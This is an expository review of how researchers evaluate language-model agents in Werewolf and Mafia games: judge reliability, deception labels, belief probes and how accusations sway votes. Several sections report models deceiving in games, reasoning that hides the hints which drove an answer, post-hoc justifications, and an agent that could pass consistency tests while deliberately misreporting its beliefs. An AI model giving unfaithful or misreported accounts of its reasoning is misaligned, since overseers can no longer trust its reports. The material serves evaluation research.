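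### Human and model judges in the AIWolf contest

AIWolfDial's *The 3rd International Workshop of AI Werewolf and Dialog System* (2025) describes a Werewolf contest in which eight teams entered the five-player track, most with agents based on OpenAI models. Four people ranked the agents in ten games on qualities such as natural speech, consistency, and whether their votes and other actions matched their statements. GPT-4o and GPT-5 also ranked the agents in those games.

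The organizers conclude that the human and model rankings correlate well. The published averages support this best for natural speech, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between the people and GPT-5 across the eight agents. The correlations are lower for the two criteria closest to reasoning, at 0.69 for freedom from contradictions and 0.71 for the match between words and actions. All three would fall without mille, a rule-based agent that both the people and GPT-5 ranked at or near the bottom.

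On contradictions, the people and GPT-5 disagreed most about Character-Lab, an agent built on GPT-5 mini. The people ranked it seventh of eight, GPT-5 ranked it in a three-way tie for second, and GPT-4o ranked it first. The model judges may have favored the style of a related model, but GPT-5 ranked GPTaku last even though its text came from ChatGPT, so the results don't show a consistent preference. The model judges also received logs that listed each player's role and team name and the winning side, any of which could have influenced their rankings.

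In the 13-player track, the organizers filled empty places with copies of the same agents, and the copies' ranks give a rough measure of how much rankings vary for reasons other than an agent's design. When ranking agents on consistency, people gave two copies of CanisLupus average ranks of 4.9 and 5.7, while GPT-5 gave them 3.7 and 6.4 for the same games. The copies may have held different roles, but a gap as large as GPT-5's makes small differences between teams hard to interpret.

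AIWolfDial's organizers also analyzed the logs and found problems that an average rank does not show. Agents often failed to answer remarks addressed to them, overlooked role claims or repeated themselves. Before anyone had had a turn to speak that day, some remarked that it was quiet. Sometimes several agents in a row agreed with the same statement, which would matter when interpreting a unanimous vote.

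### Deception labels from the players in WOLF

The players can also do the labeling. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) ran 100 eight-player Werewolf games with language-model agents but does not name the underlying model. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether by omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. The other players also labeled the statement and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The study had no human labels to check the players' labels against.

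The speakers' labels seem to measure something much broader than lying. Werewolves marked 56 of their 74 statements as deceptive (76%), but villagers marked 107 of 150 (71%). Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers often admitted to hedging or cautious omissions. Players in these games rarely say everything they suspect, so a codebook would have to specify which omissions count as deceptive.

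The study's totals also conflict. Its abstract reports 7,320 statements and deception in 31% of the werewolves' turns, but the table with the figures above covers only 324 statements.

Agarwal and colleagues treat the speakers' labels as the truth and report that the other players' accusations of deception had a precision of 71% to 73%. The counts in their accuracy table give 77%. But speakers had marked the statement as deceptive in 72% of the cases in that table, so a player who flagged every statement would have reached 72%. The same counts give a kappa of only 0.11 between the speakers' and the other players' labels.

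### Finding the mafia in human and machine games

*Hidden in Plain Text* (January 2026) treated GPT-4-Turbo's failures to name the two mafia players as a sign of successful deception. The study used 35 ten-player games between GPT-4o agents and 28 games between people, and removed the roles that the games had revealed. GPT-4-Turbo read each game up to the end of a given day. The table shows how often it named at least one mafia player.

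| Transcript up to | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |
| All transcripts | 52% | 59% |
| Random guessing | 38% | 40% |

It named both mafia players in 8% of the GPT-4o transcripts and 13% of the human ones, compared with 2% to 3% by chance. The researchers conclude that language models deceive better than people in these games.

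The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The overall averages count the same game up to four times, and a gap of six percentage points between groups of 35 and 28 games could easily be due to chance. The order also reverses on day 4, although very few games lasted that long. The GPT-4o agents wrote about 270 messages per game, averaging 110 words each, while people wrote about 73, averaging six words. The totals are roughly 30,000 words per game and 430, so the detector may have been responding to the amount or style of text.

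The researchers considered whether the long transcripts had overwhelmed the detector, but rejected this because accuracy rose as more days were added. However, part of that rise requires no ability to detect lies. Night victims are always innocent, so by day 3 of a ten-player game a reader can rule out two players. Random guessing among the other eight would then name at least one mafia player 46% of the time. The detector's 69% is still well above that.

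The detector's explanations show how easily a fluent reason can be made to fit the facts. When it suspected Elliot and River, it also cited Elliot's vote against River as support, although the researchers point out that mafia players do not usually vote against each other. In another case, it accused Ronny and River and interpreted River's vote against Ronny as an attempt to distance itself from a partner who was about to lose. Both explanations refer to real votes, so a coder looking only for cited evidence would accept them.

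### Fluent reasons and known roles

A language model that grades other agents' justifications may itself be persuaded by weak reasons. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) measured this outside games in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They asked language-model judges to mark Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 factual questions as right or wrong, with and without the reasoning behind each answer. Only 23% of the answers were right.

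When Qwen3-8B judged these answers, it accepted about half of the wrong ones without the reasoning and 86% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 29% without the reasoning and 8% with it, so a stronger judge could use the reasoning to find mistakes. But seeing the reasoning also made it too strict, and the share of correct answers it rejected rose from 9% to 44%. Even the strong judges accepted more wrong answers when they saw reasoning written by the more capable DeepSeek-V3.1. Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, and nearly all judges became more likely to reject the answer, which suggests that their verdicts depended partly on how smoothly the text read.

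*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that ordinary plausible explanations shifted judges' verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did. A judge from the same model family as the player may be especially vulnerable, since earlier studies summarized in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that judges favor models from their own family.

A judge who knows the true roles may also be swayed by whether a vote was correct. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a bias in which judges overlook faulty reasoning and consider only whether the final result is correct. A judge with this bias would rate Ben's vote against quiet Finn too highly because Finn was a werewolf.

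Saad and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against this concern. GPT-5.4 wrote two analyses of each position in a set of Avalon games, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the better one. If both analyses met all the criteria, the judge was instructed to choose the one closer to the true roles. Two people who did not know the roles made their own choices for 100 pairs. They agreed with each other on 97 pairs (κ = 0.94). One agreed with the judge on 96 pairs (κ = 0.92) and the other on 97 (κ = 0.94). On the 79 pairs where the judge had used the roles, they agreed with it on 77 and 78 pairs, respectively.

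Knowing the roles therefore did little harm in this setting. Whether the result applies more widely depends on how often the worse-argued analysis had the right answer, because only in those pairs would a judge who rates reasoning choose differently from one who rates results.

An analyst can create such cases by, for example, editing the log of the invented game so that Dan names Ben both times, leaving Ada's justification unchanged, and asking the judge to code it again. The justification reads as well as before, but the log no longer contains the contradiction. A judge that still finds a real contradiction has not checked the log. The analyst could also restore the original log and tell the judge that Dan was a villager. Ada's evidence would be the same, so the judge's assessment of her reasoning should not change.

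## Whether the stated reason matches the belief and the vote

A justification can fit the game log and still not be the reason for the vote. Ada, for example, might have decided to vote for Dan because he sounded aggressive, and noticed the two incompatible reports only afterwards.

What an agent tells the other players, what it answers when asked privately, and how it votes can all differ. A difference between its public statements and private answers is often good play. Eva, the seer, called Dan a liar without explaining why, and werewolves defend partners they know to be guilty. A difference between a villager's private answer and its vote is more surprising, because villagers rarely gain by sparing their main suspect, but it can still be sensible. For example, Ben suspected Finn most, but only Eva and Dan were close to elimination, and a vote against Dan would have forced a tie.

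### Testing faithfulness with planted hints

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason reflects what produced the decision. Researchers can't easily observe the cause of a model's decision, so they usually introduce one themselves and check whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They added cues to the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and the models followed cues that their written reasoning never mentioned.

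In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) applied the method to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. In 69.7% of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

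The models acknowledged 79.4% of the influential hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but only 53.9% of those that cited a professor's opinion and 35.5% of those that cited the model's own supposed earlier answer. A villager who follows a confident player is like a model that follows the professor. If this result carries over from exam questions to games, the justifications for votes like Cleo's will often not mention Dan.

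The rates depend heavily on the judging procedure. A second procedure accepted any reasoning that contained a listed phrase, such as "professor said", and had three other models judge the rest. This gave a rate of 97.3% for the professor hint. Mentioning a hint is a weaker standard than admitting reliance on it, because a model can mention the professor and then present its answer as its own work. Hint wording may also affect the rates. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of influential hints in Young's study but 39% in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which used less explicit hints. The 2025 study found a rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

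Young also ran separate keyword searches on the models' reasoning and their final answers. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, although the answers may omit the hint simply because they are short. A justification written for other players resembles the final answer, so an analyst who has only the public text is likely to miss influences mentioned in the private reasoning.

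Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that argue for the same answer to two logically contradictory questions, with different reasoning each time. It found that reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports cases in which the written reasoning contains nothing false but omits something important to the decision.

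### When the choice forms

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. When they pushed that activity toward a different answer, the model often changed its answer. The reasoning it then wrote sometimes contained invented facts or did not support the conclusion.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested when gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model, settles on a move in a grid maze with a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to pick a move. In the median decision, the model's pick stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model stated a choice in its reasoning, its pick had typically settled 523 tokens before that statement.

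Much of a written argument may therefore defend a choice that the model has already made. But the text can still affect the move. When Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the forced move matched the transplanted reasoning. They also describe three failures in which the model correctly wrote that a wall blocked its path and then chose to walk into it.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) uses poker to distinguish two errors. An agent may draw a conclusion that does not follow from its reasoning, or it may state one decision and carry out another. In Werewolf, an agent would make the first error by setting out Dan's contradiction and then concluding that Finn is the best target, and the second by naming Dan in the text and Finn in the vote field.

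The second kind of error was rare. When agents had to write their decision on a labeled line, it differed from their action in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When a program instead inferred the decision from phrases in the text, the apparent mismatch rate rose to 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. The program often picked the wrong option because agents mention several before choosing. Anyone analyzing Werewolf votes should therefore have agents state their conclusion in a separate field.

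The step from reasoning to conclusion was less reliable. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning, stated that a call needed only 16.7% to break even, and repeated its rule to raise if the margin exceeded five points. It then called instead of raising, because the hand looked marginal. Misapplied rules like this made up a third of Haiku's classifiable errors, and 99.5% of them were too cautious. When Wang told the agents to apply the rule mechanically, the share of decisions with this error fell from 13.9% to 6.8%.

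### Questioning a copy of the agent

MafiaScope, built by Karpov and colleagues, privately probes each living agent after every public message. It copies the instructions and conversation available to that agent and adds a question, such as asking it to rank and score the other players by suspicion. It saves the answer separately, and the game continues from the original context. If the answer stayed in the conversation, an agent that had just ranked Dan most suspicious might vote against him merely to be consistent.

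Karpov and colleagues checked this separation in two ways. They searched 113,794 messages in the saved contexts of 471 games for traces of the private questions and found none. They also ran 240 games with DeepSeek-v4-flash, and the mafia won 84 of 120 with probes and 89 of 120 without, a difference consistent with chance (p = 0.565). The margin of error for the effect of probes runs from a 15-percentage-point drop in the mafia's win rate to a 7-point rise, so the win rates alone can't exclude a moderate effect. The search of the contexts is stronger evidence, since a question that never reaches the playing agent can hardly change its play.

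The answers can still depend on how the agent is probed. For example, MafiaScope can include an agent's earlier answers in later probes, which may anchor the agent to its first suspicion.

The system also scores role reports against the true roles. The main results come from 30 Russian-language games between DeepSeek agents. In the opening round, the majority-side agents answered "unknown" to 91.6% of questions about roles and identified only 1.5% of the mafia. In the second round, based on data from 20 of the games, they identified 62.5%.

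The agents were overconfident. In 722 reports where they stated at least 80% confidence, their confidence averaged 89.6%, but only 61.4% of the roles were right. Some of the 279 errors may have been minor, because an agent that calls a doctor a villager still has the right side. Agents also overestimated how much others suspected them. They predicted suspicion 1,105 times, but the other agents reported it only 420 times.

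Karpov and colleagues compared each majority-side voter's vote with its last suspicion ranking before the vote. Agents voted for their top suspect in 176 of 204 cases (86.3%), compared with an expected 23.5% if they had picked a living player at random. The count covers only complete rankings with a single top suspect, so it excludes agents that ranked two players equally as top suspects, whose votes would probably have been harder to predict.

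A probe also needs a repeatability check because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Karpov and colleagues asked for the top suspect five times at each of nine saved points, which gives ten pairs of answers per point. The answers disagreed in 42 of the 90 pairs (46.7%).

| Phase | Saved points | Pairs that disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Introductions | 4 | 30 of 40 |
| Night | 2 | 12 of 20 |
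| Discussion | 1 | 0 of 10 |
| Voting | 2 | 0 of 20 |

The average is a poor measure of how stable the reports used to predict votes were, because all the disagreement occurred during introductions and at night. During introductions, players have almost nothing to base a suspicion on. Two random choices among six other players would differ 83% of the time, which is close to the observed 75%. The reports were perfectly stable at the voting points, but there were only two voting points.

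### Gray's vote

In a seven-player game that Karpov and colleagues follow in detail, a player named Gray cast a vote that contradicted its private report. Six players were still alive on the first day, including both mafia members, Logan and Finley. Before Logan spoke, three agents ranked Alex as the top suspect, two ranked Gray and one ranked Casey. Four agents ranked Gray first after Logan criticized Gray's interpretation of the first night, and five did after Finley joined in.

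Gray's private role report correctly labeled Logan as mafia and Bailey as a villager. In its next message, Gray voted against Bailey. The other five voted against Gray and eliminated it. The probes rule out a failure to identify Logan as the cause of Gray's vote, but they do not explain why Gray voted against Bailey. Karpov and colleagues treat such votes as candidates for replay with different wording.

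Bailey's private answers were also inconsistent with each other. When Finley spoke, Bailey's top suspect changed from Logan to Gray, but in a separate role report Bailey still labeled Gray a villager, with confidence falling only from 80 to 75. With two mafia members among the five other players, the average probability of being mafia is 40%, so the top suspect must be at least that likely to be mafia, but a player who is 75% likely to be a villager is at most 25% likely to be mafia. Bailey's vote against Gray matched its choice of top suspect and contradicted its role report, so an analyst has to decide in advance which question measures the belief.

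### How well reports predict decisions in other models

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether different questions measure the same belief. They took 500 positions from Werewolf games between frontier models and gave nine models the information available to one non-werewolf player. Each model answered 16 separate questions about whether a particular player was a werewolf. For three questions the models gave a likelihood in some form, and for the other 13 they made a decision, such as whether to vote against the player if this were the last vote of the game.

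The researchers then inferred a single degree of belief, z, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed

logit(probability of yes) = α + β × logit(z)

where α and β describe how the model responds to that question. The chance of a yes is one half when logit(z) equals −α/β. If β is 2 and α is 1.39, for example, the model becomes more likely than not to vote against a player once z passes 1/3. A larger β makes the switch sharper.

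This worked well for strong models and poorly for weak ones. For the best models, a single stated probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Strong models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, also came closest to the instructed thresholds. Weaker models often required more certainty when the same decision was worded as a bet. The 86.3% match in MafiaScope therefore probably does not hold for every model. Smolin and Wilder also used hypothetical decisions about one named player, which are simpler than choosing a target in a live game.

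Their results suggest that a probe should include the agent's private reasoning. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 positions, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers for the same position came from differences in the preceding reasoning. A probe that omits the reasoning may measure what the model would believe on a fresh attempt rather than what the playing agent believes.

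### A belief calculated outside the agent

An analyst can also compare an agent's actions with a belief that the agent did not produce. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao and colleagues used a program to estimate role probabilities for each agent from the events that agent could see, using the hand-set weights described earlier. The nine-player games had three werewolves, and the village included a witch who could poison one player. All agents ran on deepseek-chat. In some versions, an agent's prompt included a summary of the estimates and an instruction to treat the summary as a subjective signal.

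| Who received the summary | Games | Village win rate | Actions matching the top suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 0.205 | – |
| Village side only | 150 | 0.253 | 0.370 |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 0.313 | 0.092 |
| Both sides | 200 | 0.390 | 0.207 |

The main comparison used 200 pairs of games with the same random seeds. In 58 pairs, the village won only when both sides had the summary, and in 21 it won only when neither did (p < 0.001). This is strong evidence that the summary changed the results. But only about one action in five matched the program's top suspect.

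The village did better when only the werewolves had the summary than when only village players had it. If the summary worked by helping its readers find werewolves, the village should have gained most in the second case, so Gao and colleagues leave the cause open. The difference between those two versions is six percentage points, only slightly more than its standard error, so their order could be due to chance. The village also did 11 points better when only the werewolves had the summary than when no one had it. That difference is about 2.3 standard errors, so it is harder to explain by chance. Werewolves already know who the werewolves are, so the extra text may have changed their play in some other way.

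The baseline may also have been unusually weak. Its prompt kept the structure built around beliefs but left out the content, which could have confused the agents. Gao and colleagues propose two controls they have not yet run: a prompt written without a belief section from the start, and a summary with shuffled probabilities. If shuffled probabilities helped the village just as much, the information in the summary could not be the cause of the benefit.

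The witch's behavior offers a partial explanation for the 37 additional village victories. Without the summary, witches used their poison in 29 of 200 games and poisoned a village player in 22 of them. With the summary, they used it in 11 games and poisoned a village player in four. They poisoned seven werewolves in each version, so they became more cautious without finding more werewolves. Even if each of the 18 avoided mistakes had turned a loss into a win, this would explain less than half of the additional victories.

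Gao and colleagues also tried telling agents more forcefully to follow the top suspect. In 80 games per version, the share of matching actions rose only from 0.25 to 0.28, and the village's win rate went from 0.412 to 0.362, a difference well within the margin of error. The estimates were often nearly equal for several players, so agents had little reason to prefer the first name on the list.

### Why 86.3% and 0.21 do not conflict

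The 86.3% from MafiaScope comes from comparing an agent's vote with the agent's own report, while the 0.21 comes from comparing an agent's action with a separate program's calculation. The same votes can score high on one measure and low on the other. This happens in the invented game if each voter privately names the player it votes against.

| Voter | Vote against | Own private top suspect | Top suspect by calculation |
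|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Dan | Dan | Dan |
| Ben | Finn | Finn | Dan |
| Cleo | Eva | Eva | Dan |

All three votes match the voters' own reports, but only Ada's matches the program's calculation. Agents can therefore score low on the second measure even when they vote according to their own beliefs, because those beliefs may differ from the program's estimates. Agents may sometimes have good reason to disagree with the estimates, which came from rough weights and missed much of what players said.

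The two figures also cover different decisions. MafiaScope's figure includes only votes by the majority side, while the 0.21 pools both sides and several kinds of action. A werewolf's estimates usually put a fellow werewolf at the top, and it has little reason to vote against or attack that player. This explains the rate of 0.092 when only werewolves received the summary. The version where only the village side received the summary is the closest match to MafiaScope's group, and its rate was 0.370. Both rates count exact matches, so neither would include a case where the summary led an agent to drop one suspect and choose between two others.

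### What agreement between report and vote leaves unproved

In MafiaScope, the private answer cannot have caused the vote, because the playing agent never sees that answer. The two agree because the same model produced both from nearly the same conversation, so the same influence can affect both. If Cleo believes Eva is a werewolf because Dan sounds certain, Cleo's ranking and vote will both name Eva. The agreement shows that the vote fits the belief, but not whether the belief came from evidence or from Dan's tone.

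A report can also leave out part of what the agent knows. Suppose agents report a 50% probability that each of 100 targets is a werewolf, and 50 of them are. The reports look perfectly calibrated. But suppose the agents vote against 60 of the targets, including 40 werewolves, and spare the other 40, including only 10 werewolves. The votes then distinguish werewolves from villagers better than the reports do, so the agents must have used information that they did not report.

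Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, turned this into a formal test, which requires that the action reveal nothing more about the truth once the reported probability is known. A second test requires agents to shift toward the fitting action as the reported probability rises. They applied both tests to medical diagnoses by GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout. Every model failed the first test on every dataset, but knowing the action reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of only about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, compared with about 15% for Llama-4 Scout.

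Passing both tests shows only that an agent's behavior is compatible with its reports. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. In a social-deduction game, an honest but gullible agent could also pass. If Cleo always believed the most confident speaker, reported that belief accurately and voted on it, neither test would detect a problem.

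## How accusations and other players' votes move an agent

Cleo voted against Eva because Dan sounded certain. If Dan had really been the seer, the same vote might have been good, because a seer knows things that villagers don't. Whether an agent should follow other players depends on what those players know and whether they learned it independently.

### When following others is sound

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) describes a test in which a language model plays a clinician. The model sees one symptom that points to appendicitis with 66.7% accuracy, along with diagnoses from one to three other clinicians, who are each right 66.7% of the time. Suppose appendicitis and diverticulitis are equally likely at the start, and the other clinicians all say diverticulitis. One diagnosis cancels out the symptom, leaving the probability of diverticulitis at 50%. Two raise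 it to 67%, and three to 80%. A model that abandons its own diagnosis when three others disagree is therefore reasoning well, provided each of them had separate evidence.

If two of the three only repeated the first, or if all three relied on the same test result, the extra diagnoses add nothing and the probability stays at 50%. Similarly, three Werewolf players who each point out Dan's contradiction have only one piece of evidence.

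Voters can have good reason to copy earlier votes. Suppose 15 villagers vote aloud, one after another, on which of two suspects is a werewolf, and each has a private clue that is right two times out of three. If the first two name the same suspect, the third should too, even if their own clue points to the other, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after them is in the same position, so no one can infer the later voters' clues from their votes. Economists call this an information cascade.

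The first two clues are both wrong with probability 1/9 and both right with probability 4/9. Otherwise they cancel out, and the next voter is in the same position as the first. As a result, 20% of cascades settle on the wrong suspect. If all 15 voted at the same time, each using only their own clue, the majority would be wrong 9% of the time.

An agent learns from other players when it changes a belief by as much as their information justifies. Agents herd when they converge on a choice by copying, whether or not the earlier choices contain new information. Herding can produce correct votes, as it did when Qwen3-1.7B players copied one accusation in He and colleagues' Insider games, but the copied votes add no new information. Agents running on the same model may also misread a clue in the same way, so their votes may not be independent even when they don't copy each other.

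### Belief shifts after an accusation

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues published a study of how accusations change beliefs about the accuser and the target. Seven open-weight models played 200 seven-player games of Werewolf. The researchers collected 1,224 messages from these games that expressed suspicion or made a direct accusation, and tested 40 model configurations with 1 to 120 billion parameters on them.

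For each message, a model took the position of one or two surviving village-side players. For each player, it read everything that player knew before the message and rated the accuser and the target from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly werewolf). It then received the same history, the message and its earlier ratings, and reported how far the message had shifted its belief about the accuser and about the target. The shifts also ran from −3 to +3, with positive numbers meaning more suspicion.

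Before reading the message, the models could partly tell werewolves from villagers. On average, models with up to 4 billion parameters rated true werewolves 0.80 points more suspicious than true villagers, and the gap was about 1.3 points for models above 10 billion. Direct accusations raised suspicion more than hints did. When the speaker was a villager, suspicion of the target rose by 0.98 after an accusation and 0.49 after a hint, compared with 0.74 and 0.30 when the speaker was a werewolf.

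The next table combines hints and accusations and shows the change in suspicion of the target. Trusted accusers are those the model had rated −3 or −2, and distrusted accusers are those it had rated +2 or +3.

| Models | Trusted villager | Trusted werewolf | Distrusted villager | Distrusted werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 30 billion or more | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.10 | −0.12 |
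| All 40 open-weight configurations | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Six closed models | 0.63 | 0.81 | −0.46 | −0.62 |

Trusted werewolves were about as persuasive as trusted villagers, at 0.96 and 0.94. This shows how much a werewolf gains by earning trust early. It is not by itself evidence of poor reasoning, because the model could not see the roles and already believed that both accusers were villagers. Larger open-weight models followed trusted accusers slightly more than the smallest models did.

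Model size mattered when the model distrusted the accuser. When that accuser was a werewolf, the shift in suspicion toward the target fell from 0.30 in the smallest models to −0.12 in the largest, so the largest models became slightly less suspicious of the target. The trend across the 40 configurations is moderate (rank correlation −0.37, p = 0.018). Some configurations are the same model with its reasoning mode on or off, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

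### How far an accusation should move a villager

A short calculation shows which direction is correct. Suppose a villager faces five other players, two of them werewolves, and thinks the accuser is a werewolf with probability p. With no other information, each of the remaining four is a werewolf with probability (2 − p)/4. Suppose also that villagers and werewolves accuse equally often, that 70% of villagers' accusations name a werewolf, and that 10% of werewolves' accusations name their partner. After the accusation, the probability that the target is a werewolf is

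0.7(1 − p) + 0.1p

If the villager thinks the probability that the accuser is a werewolf is 0.1, the accusation raises the probability that the target is a werewolf from 0.48 to 0.64. If the accuser's probability is 0.8, the accusation lowers the target's from 0.30 to 0.22, because werewolves mostly accuse villagers. If the accuser's probability is about 0.57, the accusation leaves the target's unchanged.

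These assumed rates are plausible for the games of Yang and colleagues. They also report separate averages for true and false accusations, and comparing these with the overall averages suggests that about one in ten of the werewolves' accusations named their partner, while most of the villagers' accusations named a werewolf. The smallest models therefore moved in the wrong direction after accusations from players they strongly suspected, while the largest moved in the right direction. The sizes of the shifts are harder to judge because a point on the scale has no fixed meaning as a probability.

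The shifts in belief about the accuser are more worrying. After a direct accusation, suspicion of the accuser fell by 0.51 if the accuser was a villager and by 0.34 if the accuser was a werewolf. If both sides accuse equally often, making an accusation is no evidence of the accuser's role. If an agent trusts players more for making accusations, werewolves can easily lower its suspicion of them by accusing others.

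The study lists its lack of closed frontier models as a limitation, but an appendix reports a preliminary test of six, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They were better than the open-weight models at telling werewolves from villagers beforehand, with a gap of 2.01 points. After a werewolf's direct accusation, they became more suspicious of the accuser (0.50) and slightly less suspicious of the target (−0.13). These stronger models were therefore less credulous overall, but like the open-weight models, they still followed werewolves they trusted (0.81).

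The method may have influenced the answers. As with repeated probes in MafiaScope, seeing an earlier rating may anchor a model to it, which would make the shifts too small. Asking how far a message moved a belief could also encourage a model to report some movement. Even so, zero was the most common answer in every size group, at 33% to 45%.

Yang and colleagues showed the model the earlier rating so that it would concentrate on the new message rather than reassess the whole game. They could instead ask separate copies of the model for ratings before and after the message and take the difference. This would be noisier for any single message, but much of the noise would average out over 1,224 messages. The researchers have not yet compared the two methods. They could also insert a message with no bearing on anyone's role and check whether the models still report a shift.

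### Vote intentions after each message

Foaster, a company that builds AI agents, tracked voting intentions in one game of its Werewolf benchmark, which used models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the werewolves, Nina and Mona, and Gemini 2.5 Pro played the village. After every message on the first day, the program recorded how willing each villager was to eliminate Nina, from 0 to 100%.

| Event | Bob | Hugo | Liam |
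|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discussion | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| Eve accuses Nina | 58% | 62% | 55% |
| Liam points out that only Nina and Mona voted for Nina as mayor | 64% | 66% | 70% |
| Hugo questions Mona about this | 65% | 75% | 75% |
| Mona and Nina give similar defenses | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| Bob calls the defenses evasive and commits to voting against Nina | 85% | 85% | 80% |

The largest jump after Bob's commitment, which Foaster treats as the turning point, was Bob's own, from 65% to 85%. Liam's largest jump also followed his own message. A speaker's rise after speaking should not count as influence on the group, because it may reflect earlier reasoning or a tendency to stay consistent with the message.

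The rises for Hugo and Liam could be a response to Bob's commitment or a delayed response to the two similar defenses, which both players had already read. We can't tell which, because there is no version of the game without Bob's message. The others also reached the correct vote by following a case that Eve had started. Eve was the seer and knew that Nina was a werewolf, although she did not say so.

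A second measure from Foaster, "manipulation success", shows why influence scores should be compared with chance. It is the share of days on which the group eliminates a villager while a given model plays the werewolves. On the first day, GPT-5 scored about 93%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60% and Kimi K2 53%. The games have six players, two of them werewolves, so eliminating a player at random would remove a villager 67% of the time, or 60% if a villager had died overnight. Only GPT-5 clearly beat that baseline.

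### Measuring a leader's influence

Du and Zhang (2024), in *Helmsman of the Masses?*, tried to measure opinion leadership in seven-player Werewolf. One player holds the public office of Sheriff, sums up the discussion and recommends a vote. The other players make a provisional vote just before the Sheriff speaks and a real vote afterwards. For each day, the measure is

decision change = players who switch to the Sheriff's choice / living players other than the Sheriff

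The score for a game is the average over its days. Suppose, for example, that Dan is the Sheriff in the invented game and votes against Eva.

| Player | Provisional vote | Real vote | Counts as a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Dan | Dan | No |
| Ben | Finn | Eva | Yes |
| Cleo | Ben | Eva | Yes |
| Eva | Dan | Dan | No |
| Finn | Eva | Eva | No, already agreed |

Two of the five players switched to Dan's choice, so decision change is 2/5, or 0.4. Finn counts in the denominator even though he had already made that choice and could not switch to it. Dividing by the four players who could have switched would give 0.5. Because players who already agree stay in the denominator, a Sheriff who recommends what most players already want will score low, however much they respect the recommendation.

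The measure also includes switches that would have happened without the speech. A replay control, in which the same players vote twice with no speech in between, would show how many there are. If one of the four eligible players typically switched to Eva without the speech, only one of the two switches would be due to Dan's speech.

Du and Zhang had the moderator assign the Sheriff instead of holding an election. Players tend to elect someone they already trust, so an election would have made it hard to separate the effect of the office from the effect of that trust. Each of eight models served as Sheriff in 30 games, with GLM-3 playing everyone else. Decision change ranged from 0.037 for Yi-34B to 0.151 for Mistral-7B, with GPT-4 at 0.107. With six other players alive, GPT-4's score amounts to less than one changed vote per day.

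The researchers also compared how reliable the other players considered the Sheriff with how reliable they considered one another. A ratio above 1 means the Sheriff was trusted more than average. Mistral-7B had the lowest ratio of the eight models, at 0.820, even though it changed the most votes. When eight students each played five games alongside GLM-3 agents, the ratio was 1.341 but decision change was only 0.083. A more trusted Sheriff therefore does not necessarily change more votes. All these models are now long out of date, so the study's design is more useful today than its scores.

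### Position in the voting network

Analysts can also look for influence in the pattern of votes across many games. They represent players as points and votes as links between them, then calculate how central each player is. Fu's *Who's the Impostor?* applied this method to the Impostor Game, a four-player game similar to Undercover in which one player is the impostor. Across 90,720 games with nine models, centrality in the voting network correlated with coalition efficiency, a measure of influence, at about 0.87.

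The correlation is strong, but it does not establish that central players caused others to vote as they did. A player who often names the odd player out will agree with other good guessers even if no player influences another. If both measures come from the same votes, part of the correlation may also result from how they are calculated.

The game's speaking order provides better evidence of cause because it is random, so players' skill cannot explain its effect. Fu reports that speaking in the middle or late lowered the impostor's chance of winning by 1.11 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.55 to 1.64. This effect is far smaller than the differences between models, whose win rates as impostor ranged from 27.8% to 69.0%.

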